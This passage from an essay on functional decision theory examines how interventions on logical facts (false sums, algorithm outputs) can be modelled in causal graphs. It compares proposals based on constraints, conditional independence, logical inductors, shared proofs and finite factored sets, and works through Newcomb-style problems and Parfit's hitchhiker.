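- TC := U
- HS := 1 if TC is at least 40, and 0 otherwise
- Constraint: TF = 1.8 × TC + 32

Under do(TC = 40), the constraint makes TF equal to 104, and the patient suffers heatstroke. The intervention do(TF = 104) sets TF to the same temperature, but the model then has no solution, because the equation for TC still makes it 35, and 35 °C is not 104 °F. On the definition that Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock use, a statement holds after an intervention if it is true in every solution. When there are no solutions, "the patient suffers heatstroke" and its negation therefore both hold. Every counterpossible is vacuously true in the same way on the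 Stalnaker–Lewis account.

To avoid this, they introduce an operation called disc(), short for "disconnect". It deletes a variable's equation without replacing it with a constant. Only the constraints and the rest of the model then limit the variable's value. If we disconnect TC and set TF to 104, TC becomes 40 and the patient suffers heatstroke.

In the cholesterol model, the patient's diet determines LDL and HDL through their equations, and the total has only the constraint. The effect of do(TOT = 210) then depends on what we disconnect:

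| Disconnected | LDL | HDL | Effect on plaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No solution | No solution | Every statement is vacuously true |
| LDL | 140 | 70 | More |
| HDL | 120 | 90 | Less |
| LDL and HDL | Any pair that adds up to 210 | Any pair that adds up to 210 | Depends on the pair |

The last row represents the ambiguous intervention. The middle rows represent two definite ways of raising the total.

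Disconnecting different equations can also distinguish different physical movements. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock describe a point on a plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, X and Y, and also by its distance R from the origin and its angle θ. Each of the four variables has an equation that keeps the point where it was, and the usual geometrical formulas serve as constraints. Suppose the point is at X = 3 and Y = 4, so that R = 5, and we want to set X to 4:

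- If we disconnect R and θ, the point slides sideways to (4, 4).
- If we disconnect Y and R, it moves outwards along the line from the origin, to about (4, 5.33).
- If we disconnect Y and θ, it rotates around the origin to (4, 3).

The expression do(X = 4) does not say which of these movements we mean. Someone pushing the point would have to choose one.

A modeller can instead attach a list of allowed interventions to the model, as Beckers and colleagues do in their work on approximate causal abstraction. They are not sure that it is meaningful, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. A modeller can leave that intervention off the list. For cholesterol, the list could include interventions on LDL and HDL but omit those on total cholesterol.

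A list of allowed interventions restricts the questions we may put to a model, whereas a constraint restricts which states are possible. If do(TOT = 210) is not on the list, we get no answer, and the model need not contain any information about why. With a constraint, we can still ask about do(TOT = 210), find that it conflicts with the current equations, and use the constraint to calculate what else would have to change. A list, however, can omit an intervention that is consistent but that nobody can perform or cares about. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest treating disallowed interventions as having no solutions, but they would like a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful.

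### Changing one sum among many

LDL and HDL can each take many values, and only some combinations with total cholesterol are impossible, whereas the sum of two given numbers has only one possible value. If a variable S represents 6288 + 1048 and may take only mathematically possible values, its only value is 7336. S then trivially satisfies independent fixability, but the only available intervention is do(S = 7336), which is useless to a functional decision theorist. If S may also take the value 7000, the model contains an impossibility even when S is its only variable.

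Constraints do not help here. If they include the laws of arithmetic, do(S = 7000) has no solution no matter what we disconnect, because disc() removes equations but not constraints. To represent a logical intervention, the modeller has to leave at least some of these laws out of the constraints. A list of allowed interventions could include do(S = 7000), but the equations would then have to determine what follows from it.

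Let S be 6288 + 1048, which is 7336, and let Q be 6288 + 1049, which is 7337. We can write the equation for Q as Q := S + 1 or as Q := 7337. If we then set S to 7000, the first equation makes Q 7001, which preserves the rule that adding one more raises the total by one. The second keeps Q at 7337, its correct value. The choice is like the one between the two equations for 1048 + 6288.

One might hope that the definition of addition would settle the matter. But there is more than one way to define it:

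- Counting up the second number: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1.
- Counting up the first number: 0 + b = b, and (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1.
- Adding column by column, as children learn to do at school, with a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

Each of these gives every pair of whole numbers the same sum. We can also read each as a set of structural equations, with the sum on the left depending on whatever the definition uses to calculate it. On the first definition, 6288 + 1049 depends on 6288 + 1048. On the second, it depends on 6287 + 1049, which depends on 6286 + 1049, and so on down to 0 + 1049, and the sum S never enters the calculation. With column addition, neither sum depends on the other. The results of do(S = 7000) therefore differ:

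| Definition | 6288 + 1049 | 6289 + 1048 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up the second number | 7001 | 7337 |
| Counting up the first number | 7337 | 7001 |
| Column by column | 7337 | 7337 |

The definitions correspond to three algorithms for the same function. A logical node is supposed to represent the function's value, but the function alone does not determine which row of the table to use.

Even with Q := S + 1, the rule that adding one to the second number adds one to the total is preserved in only one direction, counting up from S. The intervention do(S = 7000) sets 6288 + 1048 to 7000 but leaves 6288 + 1047 at 7335, so raising the second number from 1047 to 1048 *lowers* the total by 335. If we also applied the rule backwards from 7000, we would find that 6288 + 0 is 5952, as happens with Williamson's 5 + 7 = 13. Wherever we stop, some law of addition fails. The do-operator puts the failure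 at the equation it replaces. In the grill example, the kerosene comes in at that equation, but nothing comes into a sum from outside.

### Whether mathematical facts have separate mechanisms

Cheryl's banana-eating and her migraines have different mechanisms, so a friend can control what she eats without changing how her deficiency affects her migraines. It is hard to find similarly separate mechanisms in arithmetic. The same few axioms determine 6288 + 1048 and every other sum, so changing an axiom to alter that sum would alter countless others.

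The best candidates for separate mechanisms are the steps of a calculation or proof, which Halpern's models of mathematical explanation can encode as equations. *Notes on can you control the past* gives an example that makes treating the steps separately attractive. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bases a bet on the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and this calculation includes the same check as an intermediate step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. If there is an arrow between the two facts, it seems it should run from the shorter calculation to the longer one.

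A program can test whether 1331 is prime without dividing by 7. If it tries 11 first, it will find that 1331 is 11 × 121 and stop. An arrow from the division by 7 to the result therefore reflects how one program reaches its answer, and does not follow from the fact that 1331 is not prime.

Within a single run, such arrows have a clear meaning, and we can test them. Suppose a program stores each sum and adds 1 to it to get the next. If we overwrite its stored value for 6288 + 1048 with 7000, it will store 7001 for 6288 + 1049. In a program that adds by columns, the same change has no effect on the next sum. These are computational interventions, and both programs' equations pass the test of modularity. From these experiments we can learn how errors spread through each program, but not what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 really were 7000.

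A functional decision theorist might fairly reply that the usual graph of Newcomb's problem contains only one logical node, N, so no second mathematical fact can conflict with it. A stray particle could make the act differ from N, and a mistake by the predictor could make the prediction differ from N, so we can set the act and the prediction separately, whatever the value of N. The only impossibility in the graph is N having a value other than its true one.

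The difficulty returns when a model has two related logical nodes, such as one for the output of the agent's function and one for the output of the predictor's shortcut. If the two outputs provably agree, we cannot set them separately, just as we cannot set Martha's "hello" and her loud "hello" separately. Yudkowsky's proposal to use a single node in such cases removes this conflict, but does not cover different calculations that only usually agree.

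The evidence for the equations that connect the logical node to physical variables is also weaker than it looks. We can type many pairs of numbers into a calculator and confirm that the display always shows their sum. This is good evidence for what the display would show if we typed in different numbers, but it is not evidence for what it would show if the same numbers had a different sum. If the keys, the circuits and the laws of physics all stayed as they are, the display would still show 7336.

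The equation D₁ := S can therefore hold under do(S = 7000) only if something in the calculator also behaves differently. A small graph leaves out this difference because it has no variables for the circuits. In a more detailed graph, the display would depend on the circuits, and the modeller would have to decide whether S changes the behaviour of every transistor or only the last step before the display.

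### Soares and a reader on where to intervene

In 2014, Soares discussed some of these issues with a reader of his blog who thought causal graphs could handle them. He had argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are common because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. In one example, a job candidate looks confident if she is going to be bold in the interview, and shy if she is going to be timid. A confident candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, regardless of how she then behaves. A shy candidate gets nothing if she is timid, and loses $10 if she is bold, because the interviewer laughs at her. Once the interview has begun, CDT recommends being timid, because being bold cannot change the first impression and may cost $10. A candidate who had committed to being bold beforehand would have looked confident and got the job.

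The reader thought that the causal model should represent differences of this kind. Suppose a psychologist fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem after reading everything the agent has ever written about decisions. The agent's present thoughts cannot affect the prediction. But if the psychologist watches the agent's face during the choice, those thoughts can affect it. In the reader's view, an agent who draws the arrows correctly will treat these two cases differently without a new decision theory.

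Copies of an agent are a harder case. Soares used a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which two copies of a deterministic agent each decide whether to give away a token. He objected that intervening on one agent's act ignores its logical connection to the other's, and asked what it means to suppose that a deterministic algorithm returns something it does not return.

The reader answered that one should not intervene on a node unless one built the model assuming that one could. In the graph for the token trade, both acts depend on a template that the agents share. Intervening on the template gives a sensible result, but intervening on one act does so only if the graph also has an arrow from that act to the other agent's decision. The reader added that if a node stands for "the decision made by an agent with this template", the graph cannot sensibly contain a copy of that node with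 a different value. This applies the idea behind independent fixability to logical nodes. Two variables for the same fact cannot be set separately, so the model should contain only one.

An arrow from one act to the other has the same drawback as the arrow between policies in MacDermott and colleagues' graph, because the other agent would draw it in the opposite direction. A graph with both arrows contains a loop. Heckerman and Shachter note that when variables influence each other in both directions, there may be no way to give every variable its own atomic intervention.

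Soares replied that he and the reader mostly agreed. He accepted that applying the do-operator in the usual way to the right graph gives the right answer, but said that the right graph includes structure many people would not call causal. He compared a graph of causal structure alone to a theory of probability in which information can travel only along causal paths.

The reader and Soares agreed that the do-operator is not the problem, that a graph in which two copies act independently is wrong, and that the agent should intervene on something the copies share. The reader regarded the extra structure as part of building a causal model properly, whereas Soares thought it went beyond a purely causal decision theory. Their disagreement is partly about the word "causal", and for exact copies it makes no difference to what the agent should do.

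Neither of them explained how to draw the graph for facts that are related but not identical. The reader's test was whether a missing arrow implies independence. Someone who knows that Q is one more than S, but has not worked out either, will find them correlated. An arrow from S to Q, an arrow from Q to S, or a common parent could each explain this correlation. As with Yudkowsky's calculators, the correlation disappears once someone has worked out the answers, and the test then allows a graph with no arrows. Under do(S = 7000), Q becomes 7001 if there is an arrow from S to Q, and stays at 7337 in the other three graphs.

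## How the arrows between logical facts could be determined

If we accept logical nodes, we still have to draw the arrows between them, and the result of an intervention such as do(S = 7000) depends on which ones we draw. We can't set a sum to a false value and observe what happens, so we need some basis other than experiment for choosing the arrows.

### Finding the algorithm and following its effects

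Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles to basing a decision theory on graphs of this kind. The first is that nobody knows how to construct the graph from a description of the world. CDT has a milder version of this problem, because a detailed enough description of a robot contains only transistors, and someone has to decide which of them make up "the robot's act". A graph with logical nodes also has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. An agent would need to recognise that its opponent runs the same algorithm, even if the opponent's program is disguised or written in a different language.

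No method can determine the arrows between logical facts in every case, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. An agent that faces a single choice needs to compare only two outputs, but matching outputs do not establish an arrow between them. For example, a program that always returns "cooperate" matches any agent that cooperates, but it would have returned "cooperate" whatever the agent's algorithm returned.

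The second obstacle is that nobody knows how a change to one logical node should affect the others. If an opponent's algorithm is "do what the agent does 80% of the time, and nothing otherwise", changing the agent's output clearly changes the opponent's. Soares and Fallenstein ask about algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, such as those of players who rely on a rough model of the agent's behavior.

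Changing one logical fact might also change too much else. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and pictures one with laws of nature radically unlike ours, because our laws rely on mathematics. He concludes that a world in which the agent's algorithm returned something else would have no atoms or electrons, and so nothing of value. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several readings of the same false sum, including one on which ordinary algebra implies that no number equals itself and another on which only addition changes.

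MacAskill also considers a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thinks the natural graph has no arrow from the agent's algorithm to this prediction, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes. The decision theory researcher Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, suggests how a weak arrow could arise. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of the reason a particular Scot takes both boxes. If that Scot's algorithm had returned "one box", perhaps those 10% would have taken one box too. The arrow in this example depends on the assumed explanation of why people choose as they do.

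### An opponent who copies 80% of the time

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Let N be the output of the agent's algorithm and O the opponent's move. Let X be a random variable, independent of N, that is "copy" with probability 0.8 and "reverse" with probability 0.2. In the graph that Soares and Fallenstein want, O has arrows from both N and X:

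- Act := N
- O := N if X is "copy", and the other move if X is "reverse"

With the same payoffs as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two interventions give:

- do(N = cooperate): 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- do(N = defect): 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent therefore cooperates. EDT gives the same figures by conditioning on the act, and under both theories cooperation is better only when the opponent copies more than 75% of the time.

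This calculation starts from the graph, and nothing in the rule for intervening supplies one. Suppose an observer who has not worked out the agent's output thinks it 60% likely to be "cooperate". The observer's probabilities are then:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| N = cooperate | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| N = defect | 0.08 | 0.32 |

At least three graphs are consistent with this table. The opponent may copy the agent, as above. The agent's algorithm may instead consult the opponent's, in which case the arrow runs from O to N. Or both algorithms may begin with the same subroutine for assessing the game and then continue separately, so that N and O have a common parent. All three graphs give the same expectations to someone who merely observes one player's move, but they disagree about interventions on N:

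| Graph | Chance that O is "cooperate" under do(N = cooperate) | Same chance under do(N = defect) | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N → O | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| O → N | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.12 |
| Common parent | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2.12 |

In the second and third graphs, the intervention cuts the only connection between N and O, so the opponent's chance of cooperating stays at 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, and the agent should defect.

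Writing the dependence into the problem avoids the question. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) represents the environment as a program that takes the agent's policy as input. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the program calls the policy once for the agent and once for the twin, so their moves always match. For the 80% copier, it could call the policy a second time and reverse the answer one time in five. This produces the first graph, but only because whoever wrote the program had already decided that the opponent's move comes from the agent's policy.

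An agent that meets a real opponent has to work out for itself which arrows exist. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to, and there is an arrow from N to their prediction, then cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The programmers know a great deal about how the agent's algorithm works, but they do not run it, and their 90% accuracy is not enough to determine whether their knowledge justifies an arrow.

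### Which function a machine computes

The first obstacle is worse if there is no fact about which algorithm a machine runs. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 2 + 2 it displays "−4". If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator negates the sum, which is a different function. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both machines compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is no fact about whether the two physical processes run the same algorithm until somebody interprets their displays.

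He applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor simulates the agent, whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we read its output. FDT would then recommend taking one box on one reading and both boxes on another.

A defender of FDT can reply that the graph does not need the two functions to be identical. Let S now be the sum of whatever numbers we enter into both calculators, and let D₁ and D₂ be their displays as we would read them. We can write D₁ := S and D₂ := −S. Anyone who learns one display can work out the other, and an intervention on S changes both, whatever people abroad mean by a minus sign. The same is true of a simulation that prints "2" when the agent would take one box. The predictor fills the opaque box when she sees a "2", however we interpret the symbol.

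This reply deals with relabelled outputs, but MacAskill has a further worry. Most theories of when a physical system carries out a computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states, and many mappings are usually available. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of them. An intervention on N would then change the economy too, and the agent would have to consider effects that plainly have nothing to do with its choice.

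The theory of causal abstraction excludes some of these mappings, because it requires the system and the algorithm to agree under interventions as well as in undisturbed runs. For example, someone who invented a mapping to fit the past ten years of economic data could not expect it to predict the effect of a central bank changing an interest rate. But, as with neural networks, this test allows too many mappings unless a further condition rules out contrived recodings.

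Demski accepts that a good theory of computation should not imply that most physical processes run a great many algorithms at once, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory. He also says he has other reasons to need facts about which computations are happening, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. He also replies that a Bayesian already treats the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and can treat logical counterfactuals the same way. On this view, two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs and choose differently without either making a mistake. MacAskill counts that result against FDT.

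### Arrows from conditional independence

*Operationalizing FDT*, a March 2026 post by Hebbar, tries to explain what the arrows mean. Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others and not the reverse. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the fact that the agent's algorithm returns "one box" causes the predictor's decision to fill the opaque box. Hebbar also gives a purely mathematical example, in which exactly two pairs of a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. It seems natural to say that there are two pairs partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but odd to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two pairs.

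Hebbar thinks conditional independence can account for this intuition, as it does for ordinary causal graphs. An agent that cannot work everything out needs probabilities for logical facts and combinations of them anyway, and his first proposal starts from these joint probabilities. The method is to check which facts are independent of each other, both unconditionally and conditional on other facts, and then look for a graph that implies the same pattern. In practice he would start with an intuitive guess at the graph and revise it until the independences match. He says a proper formalisation would remove the guess.

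The output is usually a set of graphs rather than a single graph. Two dependent variables could have an arrow in either direction or a common parent, as N and O do. With three variables, some patterns narrow the choice. In the gas grill, the knob and the igniter are independent, but each is related to the flame. This fits arrows from both into the flame, but not arrows from the flame to both, which would normally make the knob and the igniter correlated. A chain such as knob → gas level → flame implies only that the knob and the flame are independent once we know the gas level, and the reversed chain, flame → gas level → knob, implies the same. But do(Flame = 1) can change the knob only in the reversed chain.

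*Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* gives a related example, in which a textbook algorithm builds a network from joint probabilities. The variables are rain, a sprinkler, and whether the ground is wet and slippery. The person building the network lists them in reverse alphabetical order, so "wet" comes first. The algorithm draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, and it draws one from "wet" to "rain". The finished network represents the probabilities correctly, but anyone who used it to predict the effects of a garden hose would wrongly conclude that wetting the ground makes rain more likely.

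Hebbar knows that several graphs can fit the same probabilities but differ under intervention. He answers that real causal graphs contain many variables, so if one thing does not cause another, some other variable will probably reveal it. *A simple rule for causation* (2026), his short post from a few weeks earlier, explains how. If something is related to A but independent of B, then A is not upstream of B. For example, pressing the igniter is related to how well the meat cooks but independent of the knob, so the meat is not upstream of the knob. If everything related to A is also related to B, we can be moderately confident that A is upstream of B.

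The rule works on the 80% copier if the observer can also consider X. When the opponent cooperates, the moves match in 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, of cases. When the opponent defects, they match in 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. X is therefore related to O but independent of N, so O is not upstream of N. To exclude the graph with the common subroutine, the observer can look for later steps in the agent's algorithm that affect N but are unrelated to O. If there are such steps, N is not upstream of O, and the agent should defect. This method improves on drawing arrows by intuition, but it depends on which variables the observer thinks of and on the probabilities. If the observer had thought cooperation exactly 50% likely, X would have been independent of both O and N and would not have helped determine the direction.

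The rule does not help with facts that determine each other exactly. Let S again be 6288 + 1048 and Q be 6288 + 1049. For someone who knows that Q is one more than S, anything related to S is related to Q and vice versa, so the rule leaves open whether do(S = 7000) changes Q. The same is true of the outputs of two programs that provably agree. A modeller could merge such outputs into one node, as Yudkowsky does, but merging S and Q would amount to deciding that Q changes whenever S does.

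The correlations also disappear once an agent has worked out S and Q, as they did with Yudkowsky's calculators. Hebbar suggests that the agent could return to its earlier beliefs or erase the arguments that led it to the answer, but he doesn't propose a definite way to do either. To get an informative graph, the agent would have to forget the values of S and Q but remember how they are related.

Perhaps an agent could instead learn the arrows by acting and watching what happens. Demski imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. He suggests that the robot might more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than discover that the two run on separate computers and do not affect each other. He adds that methods for learning causes from data do not distinguish uncertainty about logic from uncertainty about physics, so they would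 tend to produce logical arrows by accident.

The usual way to check such a conclusion would be to let a coin decide some of the robot's moves. If the simulation has no access to the coin, its moves will stop matching the robot's. A causal decision theorist would take this as evidence that the robot never controlled the simulation. A functional decision theorist would reply that the coin overrides the algorithm's output in one machine, so the experiment tests for an arrow from the act, not one from N.

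### Returning to an earlier stage of a logical inductor

Hebbar's second proposal makes the idea of an earlier state more precise by using a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced the method, which works like a betting market. Each statement has a price between 0 and 1 on each day, which serves as its probability because a bet on the statement pays 1 if it is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually lists statements it has proved. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the theorems follow a simple pattern, traders could keep profiting from prices that never reflected it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern, often long before the individual theorems are proved.

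The input is a formal theory with its theorem prover, and the output is a list of prices for every day. Since the list includes combined statements such as "S = 7336 and Q = 7337", one can look for correlations in it. To examine facts that the inductor has since learned, one goes back to a day when it had not. The choice of day matters:

| What the inductor has learned | How S and Q are related | Graphs that fit |
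|---|---|---|
| Neither sum, and nothing that connects them | Independent | No arrow needed |
| That Q = S + 1, but neither sum | Each determines the other | An arrow either way, or a common parent |
| Both sums | No uncertainty remains | Any graph, including one with no arrows |

An agent in Newcomb's problem would need a day on which the inductor already expected the prediction to match N but was still uncertain about N, and there may be no such day. If the agent's algorithm is short and the predictor's is long, the inductor may learn N before it learns anything about how the predictor works. The order in which an inductor learns facts reflects how hard they are to compute, which is a poor guide to which facts depend on which. The inductor's guarantees also apply only in the long run, so its prices on any particular early day may be bad.

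Demski regards logical inductors as a substantial answer to one of Schwarz's objections, that an agent certain of the laws of arithmetic cannot have coherent probabilities for what follows from a false output. An inductor's prices behave much like probabilities without requiring certainty about everything that follows from its information. But Demski says that researchers have so far used logical inductors only to define a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which measures how likely one statement is given another, as EDT does, and has no direction. Getting arrows from the prices still requires looking for patterns of independence, with the same limits as before.

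### Shared information

Two facts can be related even for someone who is certain of both. If two long essays share many unusual sentences, we conclude that one writer copied the other or that both used the same source, although there is only one example of each essay and we have read them both. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf developed this idea in *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2010). Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints a string of symbols x, and K(x, y) the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. The information that x and y share is, apart from small corrections,

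I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

If the essays have nothing in common, printing both takes about as much code as printing each separately, and I is close to zero. The algorithmic Markov condition is the ordinary Markov condition with this measure in place of probabilities. Given the shortest descriptions of an object's direct causes, only the object's effects can help shorten its own description further.

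The input is therefore a set of individual strings, and the output is a set of graphs that fit. The measure is symmetrical, so we cannot tell from two strings alone who copied whom. Janzing and Schölkopf add a second principle that can determine the direction when we have probabilities for the two variables. The probabilities of the cause should share no information with the rule by which the effect depends on it. In the 80% copier, describing N first takes two unrelated numbers, 0.6 for the chance of cooperation and 0.8 for the chance of copying. Describing O first takes three numbers, 0.56 for the opponent's chance of cooperating, and 0.857 and 0.727 for how often the agent matches each of the opponent's moves. These three numbers are related, because all of them can be calculated from 0.6 and 0.8, so the principle favours the arrow from N to O.

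The measure is seriously limited for mathematical facts because it ignores how long they take to compute. A very short program can print the first million digits of π, so by this measure those digits contain almost no information. The output of the agent's algorithm is one of two words, so it can share at most one bit with anything. Also, no algorithm can calculate K for every string.

Hebbar's third proposal replaces the shortest program with the shortest proof. Two facts are related if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined, because the proofs share some steps. He would extend this to heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without proving it, since people often become confident of mathematical statements that they cannot prove. He sees a great advantage in nobody having to forget anything. The method takes the facts and the arguments for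 them, and again produces a pattern of independence from which to draw a graph. He would still want to check that the graphs match his intuitive idea of logical causation.

The sums S and Q are a useful test. Suppose that the shortest proofs add column by column:

| Column | S = 6288 + 1048 | Q = 6288 + 1049 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Tens, with 1 carried | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 |
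| Hundreds, with 1 carried | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Thousands | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

The proofs of S and Q share three of their four steps, so S and Q are related. Each proof's remaining step, 8 + 8 = 16 for S and 8 + 9 = 17 for Q, plays no part in the other proof, so by Hebbar's rule neither sum is upstream of the other. Their common parents in the graph are the three shared columns.

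If addition is instead defined by counting up the second number, the proof of Q consists of the proof of S and one further step. Everything related to S is then related to Q, but the further step is related only to Q, so the rule now favours an arrow from S to Q. Unlike the method based on probabilities, this method can fix the direction even for two facts that determine each other. But the direction depends on the proof system, just as the effect of do(S = 7000) depended on the definition of addition.

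Shared proofs also don't show how one fact would change with another. A reader commenting on Hebbar's post asked whether the measure could represent negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. The reply was that having a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove. An opponent who always copies the agent would share about as much with the agent's algorithm as one who always does the opposite. The agent should cooperate with the first and defect against the second, so it needs the equation for O as well as the arrow.

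### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts with a finite set of possible states of the world, rather than a list of variables. A variable is any way of dividing these states into groups. The 80% copier has four states, one for each combination of N and O. "Do the two moves match?" is also a variable, because it divides the four states into two groups of two.

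A *factorisation* of the set is a collection of variables, called factors, such that each combination of their values picks out exactly one state. The four states have three factorisations into two factors:

- N and O
- N and whether the moves match
- O and whether the moves match

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Garrabrant counts one variable as earlier than another if its history is only part of the other's. In the second factorisation, the history of N is N alone, while the history of O contains both factors, because O depends on what the agent does and whether the opponent matches it. N is therefore earlier than O. In the third factorisation, O is earlier than N.

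The factors have to be independent, so the probabilities can be used to choose between these factorisations. The first is excluded because N and O are correlated. The third is excluded because the moves match in 86% of cases when the opponent cooperates and in 73% when the opponent defects. Only the second remains, since the moves match 80% of the time whatever N is. The method thus takes a set of states, with facts about which variables are independent, and produces an order in time. Here it puts N before O, even though an ordinary graph with only these two variables could have an arrow in either direction. Garrabrant's proofs also allow for hidden factors behind the observed states. As with Hebbar's rule, the method assumes that independences are not coincidences, and it gives no direction if cooperation is exactly 50% likely.

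Applying this method to logical facts requires including mathematically impossible states, since the agent's algorithm has only one output. Garrabrant's theory takes the set of states as given and does not determine which impossible states belong in it or how probable they are.

A variable can also be earlier than another without causing it. Suppose the gas grill had a dial that always showed the knob's setting. The dial's history would be the knob, and the flame's history would include the knob and the igniter, so the dial would be earlier than the flame. But forcing the dial to a different reading would not change the flame. If the dial never fails, the theory cannot represent this difference between the dial and the knob, because they divide the states into the same groups and count as one variable. They become two variables only if we add states in which the dial sticks.

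The same applies to the agent's act and N, the output of its algorithm. If the act always equals the output, the two are a single variable, and CDT and FDT use the same intervention. To separate them, we have to add states in which a stray particle makes the agent do something other than what its algorithm returned.

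## Cutting arrows, forgetting observations and conditioning

An agent that trusts the arrows in its graph may still have observed something that depends on the node it wants to set. This rarely happens with physical interventions, because the effects of an act come after it. A cook deciding how high to turn the gas cannot yet have seen how the meat came out. But a logical node does not occur at a particular time, so the agent may see the results of a prediction that depends on the node before it chooses.

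### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into town if the agent agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay once it is in town?

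Let N be what the agent's decision procedure returns when it finds itself in town, and assume that the driver errs equally often with people who would pay and people who would refuse. She gives the agent a lift if N is "pay" and she judges correctly, or if N is "refuse" and she judges wrongly. Before the agent has observed anything, the two interventions give:

- do(N = pay): 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
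- do(N = refuse): 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is far better, but the agent chooses in town, when it already knows that the driver took it there. If it keeps this observation while it compares its options, refusing comes out better by the $1,000 it saves. CDT and EDT agents both refuse for this reason, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

Keeping the observation that the agent is in town changes what do(N = refuse) represents. An agent that would refuse can be in town only if the driver misjudged it, so the agent treats an error that had a 1% chance of happening as certain.

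### Four versions of the logical do-operator

One can define the ordinary do-operator in two ways. The first is to cut the arrows into the act's node and then condition on the chosen value. The second adds a step, which is to forget the values of everything downstream of the node before conditioning. *Operationalizing FDT* points out that these definitions agree for physical acts, where nobody has yet seen anything downstream, and disagree for logical nodes. It is also possible to forget without cutting, which makes four versions:

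| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: refuses to pay the driver | Option 2: pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3, which is EDT: refuses | Option 4: pays |

N has no parents in the hitchhiker's graph, so there are no arrows into it to cut and only the columns matter. The agent pays if it forgets that it is in town but still remembers how its output affects the driver.

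The four options leave out the usual procedure for working out what *would have* happened. In that procedure, the agent uses the fact that it is in town to revise the probability that the driver judged correctly, then recalculates whether it would have got a lift. If the agent had thought it was 50% likely to pay, the driver is still 99% likely to have judged correctly. The expected values are again −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, so the agent pays. But if the agent had been 99.9% sure that it would refuse, being in town makes it about 91% likely that the driver was wrong. The expected values are then about −$910,000 for paying and −$90,000 for refusing, so the agent refuses. The result depends on how likely the agent thought it was to pay, which makes no difference under option 2.

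### Putting the observation into the node's name

An FDT agent pays the driver without having to forget anything. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only in the name of the node to be set. Once in town, the agent sets the node for "what my procedure returns in town" and uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for Gary Drescher's Transparent Newcomb problem. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent can see into both. The predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box upon seeing it full. The graph needs two logical nodes, one for the procedure's output on seeing a full box and one for its output on seeing an empty box. The prediction controls what the agent sees, and therefore which of the two nodes determines its action.

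Suppose Fiona, the FDT agent, sees the million. She sets the "full" node to each option in turn. If she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the expected payoffs are:

- do(N_full = one box): 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- do(N_full = two boxes): 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Fiona takes one box. When she considers taking both, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box, although she is looking at a full one. If she had also conditioned on the full box, she would have compared $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and taken both.

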